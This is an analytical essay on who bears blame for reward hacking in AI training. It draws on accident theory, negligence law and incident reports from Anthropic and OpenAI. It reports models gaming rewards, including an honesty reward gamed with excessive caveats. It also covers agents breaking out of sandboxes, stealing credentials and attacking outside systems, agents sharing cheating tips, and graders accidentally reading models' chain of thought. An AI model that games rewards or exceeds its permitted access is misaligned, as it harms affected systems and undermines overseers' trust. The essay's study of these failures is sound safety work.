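If the training method is to blame, similar exploits should appear at developers with different staff and review processes. To some extent they do. Xiaomi and several other developers found agents copying published answers, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its more capable models were getting better at exploiting flawed tasks and rewards. The proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every useful proxy is hackable gives a reason to expect this. But similar exploits can also come from bad habits that companies share, such as rushing to beat one another. A better test of the method is whether exploits persist at a company that checks its work thoroughly and takes its time.

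| Explanation | Where flaws should cluster | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Careless individuals | A few authors, compared with others on similar tasks | Training or replacing those authors |
| Overloaded organisation | Periods of rapid growth, unreviewed tasks, shared code | Slower production or more review |
| Training method | All developers that use it, including careful ones | A different method, or weaker optimisation |

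Both the training method and the organisation using it may be at fault. The method may create opportunities to cheat, while the organisation determines how many reach training. Gray Swan's tests found a wide gap in cheating rates between models, which the method cannot easily explain because the developers presumably share it. However, the tests measured how the models behaved, not how many flaws their training environments had contained.

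### Swiss cheese and normal accidents

Researchers who study industrial and medical accidents have argued for decades about individual and structural causes. In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasted a "person approach", which blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness, with a "system approach", which looks at the conditions in which people work. By one assessment he cites, about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless, but nobody has a comparable figure for reward functions.

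Reason's best-known idea is the Swiss cheese model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes it as a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm occurs when the holes line up. For a training environment, the barriers might be an automated scan, a human reviewer and a monitor that watches the agent during training. If each misses 10% of flaws and their failures are independent, only one flaw in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same subtle 10%, one in ten gets through.

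The safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that barriers fail independently. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews this and other objections. Some critics think the model presents accidents as a straight line of causes, when causes and effects often influence each other. Others find it too vague for an investigator to know what counts as a hole. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model, but said he never meant it to be scientific in that sense.

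In 1997 Reason also raised a doubt that matters more for assigning fault, that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident. Other writers have since warned that investigators can end up looking for a manager to blame when someone close to the accident simply made a mistake. An investigator can find some defect in any large organisation after an accident, so finding one is weak evidence of a structural cause unless the defects also cluster in the way such a cause would produce.

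Charles Perrow drew a darker conclusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties he thought made some accidents inevitable, or "normal". Interactive complexity means parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part rapidly affects the others, leaving little time to intervene.

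Adding safeguards may not help. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that they make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues repeat his example of a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, which engineers had installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They also don't have to predict every accident, since a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

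A rival school of researchers studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are simpler and more loosely coupled than the ones Perrow worried about. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and left plenty of space between aircraft.

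Training an AI agent looks interactively complex, since habits learned on one task can appear on another. But it is less tightly coupled than a reactor, because developers save copies of the model during training and can return to an earlier one when something goes wrong.

### Anthropic's freeze

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains an unusually detailed history of flawed environments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic published it on 31 August, after some of those models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company has an interest in making its remedies look good, but much of what it disclosed is unflattering.

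Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to exploit rewards, and Anthropic did not detect this until late in training. The company then expanded its monitoring from a handful of automated classifiers to a review of every environment before and during training.

In February 2026 that monitoring revealed two odd habits in Claude Mythos Preview, then in training. The model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose instructions did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a copy saved before the model learned these habits.

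Both habits resemble the failures Perrow described. The honesty reward was a safeguard that created a new problem, like the zirconium in the reactor, though with much milder results. The notes came from an interaction between tasks, so someone who examined only the tasks where they appeared might never have found the cause. But the loss was three days of work, because training could be rewound. If an agent attacks another company's computers during training, rewinding can't undo the damage.

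By spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each environment the automated review flagged, and exploits and configuration errors appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying code, set a common specification for rewards and environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone could train on it again.

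During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in production for problems that included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as exploits. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary.

| Fact | Explanation it best supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits in Sonnet 3.7 noticed late | Organisation and method | Training taught the model to exploit rewards, and monitoring was too thin to catch it early |
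| Honesty reward gamed with disclaimers | Mainly method | Caveats earned the reward without the honesty it was meant to encourage |
| Environments built faster than staff could vet them | Organisation | Output grew faster than the capacity to check it |
| Month-long freeze | Organisation | Slower production gave staff time to find and repair flaws |
| Over 10% of environments flagged | Mainly organisation | Many problems had already passed into production |
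| Correct warnings dismissed | Individuals or organisation | The answer depends on how often the warnings were false and how much time reviewers had |

Individual carelessness is the hardest explanation to assess, because Anthropic does not report who introduced each flaw or which reviewer dismissed each warning. Whoever wrote the honesty reward could perhaps have guessed that adding caveats would be an easy way to look honest, since people do it too. The case of the reviewers who dismissed warnings is more serious, because someone had already told them where to look.

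Even so, a reviewer who dismisses a correct warning may be responding sensibly to an unreliable monitor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that the monitor flags 90 of them along with 180 sound ones. Two-thirds of the warnings are false, and a hurried reviewer will soon expect the next one to be false too. If nearly all the warnings were correct, the same dismissals would look careless. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise, so it apparently thinks both could be improved.

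The organisational explanation has the best support, since Anthropic itself says that production outpaced review. But better organisation would probably not have removed the problem. Some flawed environments still escape detection after the overhaul, and Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* says that "our industry lacks a general solution" to reward hacking. One of the researchers expects reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter.

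There are signs of the same pressure at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the July break-in as apparently an extended form of reward hacking. The agents shared tips on a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the hardest 22%. Anthropic has also found that environments which invite cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. A task with no honest way to score gives an optimiser a strong incentive to cheat, whichever company built it.

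In the reward-seeker experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew were exploitable, to test how much damage such environments can do. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. Flawed environments can therefore lead to behaviour much more dangerous than an agent circling a lagoon, and a company that knows this should take more care with them.

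The experiment does not show that flawed environments caused the real incidents, though Anthropic suspected in August that they had contributed. When it later assessed four incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for one of the main problems, a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. That tendency did not increase over the training runs examined, which suggests the environments were not directly rewarding it.

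### The grader that could read the model's thoughts

Another error recurred at Anthropic, and its history is better documented than that of most exploits. Modern language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text for signs that a model intends to cheat. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write only reasoning that looks good, so Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep the reasoning away from the code that calculates the reward.

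In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was a fault in the training pipeline, not a reward exploit, because no agent had discovered or exploited anything, but it shows how an organisation deals with a type of mistake it has made before.

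Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the error as part of a longer series. A separate technical error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples. Before that, graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that once Anthropic noticed the small leak in Opus 4.6, it should have changed its process so that reasoning could not leak again by any route.

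Redwood also estimates that a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the larger error in the 4.6 models, and a couple of person-weeks enough to build a process that would catch such environments fairly reliably before training. It presents these figures as wild speculation about what happened inside the company. It guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it.

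Arithmetic supports the estimate of a few hours. Redwood suggests looking at exactly what the reward code received in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples contain the model's reasoning, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have caught the smaller leak only about 1% of the time if that leak affected one sample in 10,000.

Redwood made its estimate with hindsight, and it notes that an inspector would have needed to know to look for exposed reasoning. That is a good defence for the first leak but a much weaker one for the next, because by then the company knew which mistake to look for.

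Redwood does not take the leaks as typical of Anthropic's safety work, noting that preserving readable reasoning was not a top priority there and that the company relied on it little when arguing that the models were safe. The low priority helps explain why nobody built the check, but a couple of person-weeks would be little work even for a secondary safeguard.

OpenAI made the same mistake despite a policy against it. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a new automated scan found that graders had received the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly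 agrees, but warns that companies need practices that prevent such errors before they affect several models.

The two developers probably had the same problem because both had many people writing graders in a large and changing body of code, with no automatic check on what the graders could access. The method they share is not at fault, because the leak was not found through optimisation. An organisational fault like this can appear across a whole industry if its companies organise their work in similar ways.

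### What a company knows after the tenth time

American courts have a rule for recurring hazards. In *Erikson v J.I.B. Realty Corp* (2004), a woman said she had slipped on the pavement outside a supermarket's delivery door, where an icy-looking streak ran down from a stack of milk crates. She had noticed something similar there ten times in six months. The store's manager testified that he would hose down the spills or cover them with sawdust, rock salt or ice melt.

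A New York appeals court held that a defendant who knows about a recurring hazard has notice of each recurrence, even without proof that anyone knew about it on the day. A general awareness that something dangerous might be present is not enough. The court allowed the claim against the supermarket to go ahead without deciding whether it was liable. It upheld the dismissal of the claim against another defendant, J.I.B. Realty, because there was too little evidence that J.I.B. had known about the ice.

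The manager's salt was a patch. It may have worked well each time, but spreading it repeatedly was evidence that the store knew where the ice kept forming and still hadn't moved the crates. A company's record of patches can be similar evidence. A single patch shows that somebody solved a problem, but ten patches for the same kind of exploit show that the company knew another was likely and still hadn't fixed the underlying cause.

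A more specific record gives a developer more notice. Every developer knows that rewards can have loopholes, but the court thought that sort of general awareness insufficient. "Our graders have seen the model's reasoning before" is much more specific. A warning that names a particular environment is more specific still, because it gives notice of the instance as well as the type. The dismissed warnings at Anthropic are therefore potentially more serious than the flaws that nobody had flagged.

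When the same kind of flaw keeps appearing, some of the blame can shift from the people who introduce it to the people who know about the pattern. Suppose a new engineer writes an environment in which the grader can read the model's reasoning. If nobody has mentioned the earlier leaks and the shared template makes the mistake easy, most colleagues would have done roughly the same. The manager who knew about those leaks and left the template alone has much less of an excuse. If the manager had fixed the template and the engineer had bypassed it to save time, most of the blame would fall on the engineer.

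Managers can also anticipate errors in a way that authors can't. Booth and colleagues found that more than half of the trained designers they tested got a very simple reward wrong, so managers can't count on everyone getting complicated ones right. If 10% of environments usually have problems, someone in charge of 1,000 can expect about 100 bad ones and plan enough review to catch most of them.

After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic knew that it could miss exploits until late in training, so it built better monitoring. By spring it knew that the new system was under strain, and in April it stopped to rebuild it. The longer the company kept adding environments after it recognised the strain, the stronger the case against those who set the pace. The company does not say in its account how long that was.

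Tying blame to knowledge may give a company a reason not to look for exploits. OpenAI found its leaks because it built a scanner, and it would have had less to explain if it had never looked. The answer is to hold developers responsible for what a reasonable search would have found, as well as for what they did find. Under that standard, a company that looks, reports and repairs is in a better position than one that stays ignorant.

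### Does a structural cause excuse everyone?

Explaining exploits by structural causes can let everyone involved avoid responsibility. The developer of a flawed environment can blame the workload, the manager can blame reinforcement learning, and the company can blame its competitors. In a large project, one person may have written the environment, another may have written the shared grading code, and a third may have dismissed a warning, so each contribution may look too small to count as a fault.

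But the structure exists because someone at Anthropic decided how many environments to build and how many people would review them. The April freeze showed that the company could stop production when it thought the problem was serious enough. Once a company knows that its way of working keeps producing flaws, the people with the authority to change it are responsible for choosing to continue unchanged.

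Courts sometimes infer fault from the way a business chooses to operate. Under the New Jersey Supreme Court's "mode-of-operation" rule, a customer injured by a hazard that self-service creates does not have to prove that the owner knew about the hazard. The court infers negligence, and the owner can then rebut the inference. The rule is specific to self-service businesses, so it is only an analogy for AI training. Still, a company that trains agents by searching for whatever scores well has chosen a method that predictably produces exploits, so it can't defend itself for long by saying it didn't know about each one.

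A developer's right to rebut the inference of fault is as important as the inference itself. The developer can argue that it isolated its agents, watched them closely, kept earlier copies of the model and removed flawed tasks promptly. Whether those precautions are enough depends on the harm at stake and the burden of doing more, as in Hand's formula. For some tasks, the right precaution may be not to run the training at all.

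Perrow would have gone further and abandoned any technology whose accidents are both inevitable and catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues would first try to simplify it. Reward designers can do this to some extent, since Zhong and colleagues' repairs held up best where all the tasks shared one grading program. Anthropic's common specification for rewards also moves toward simplicity. A company that ignores such options cannot fairly say that the method left it no choice.

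Competition excuses some failures better than others. A company that gave up reinforcement learning on its own would probably fall behind rivals that kept using it. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after the summer's incidents, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. If that remedy requires every developer to act, governments and the other companies share the fault for not adopting it. But no rival forced Anthropic to leave a known type of leak unchecked, and Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks.
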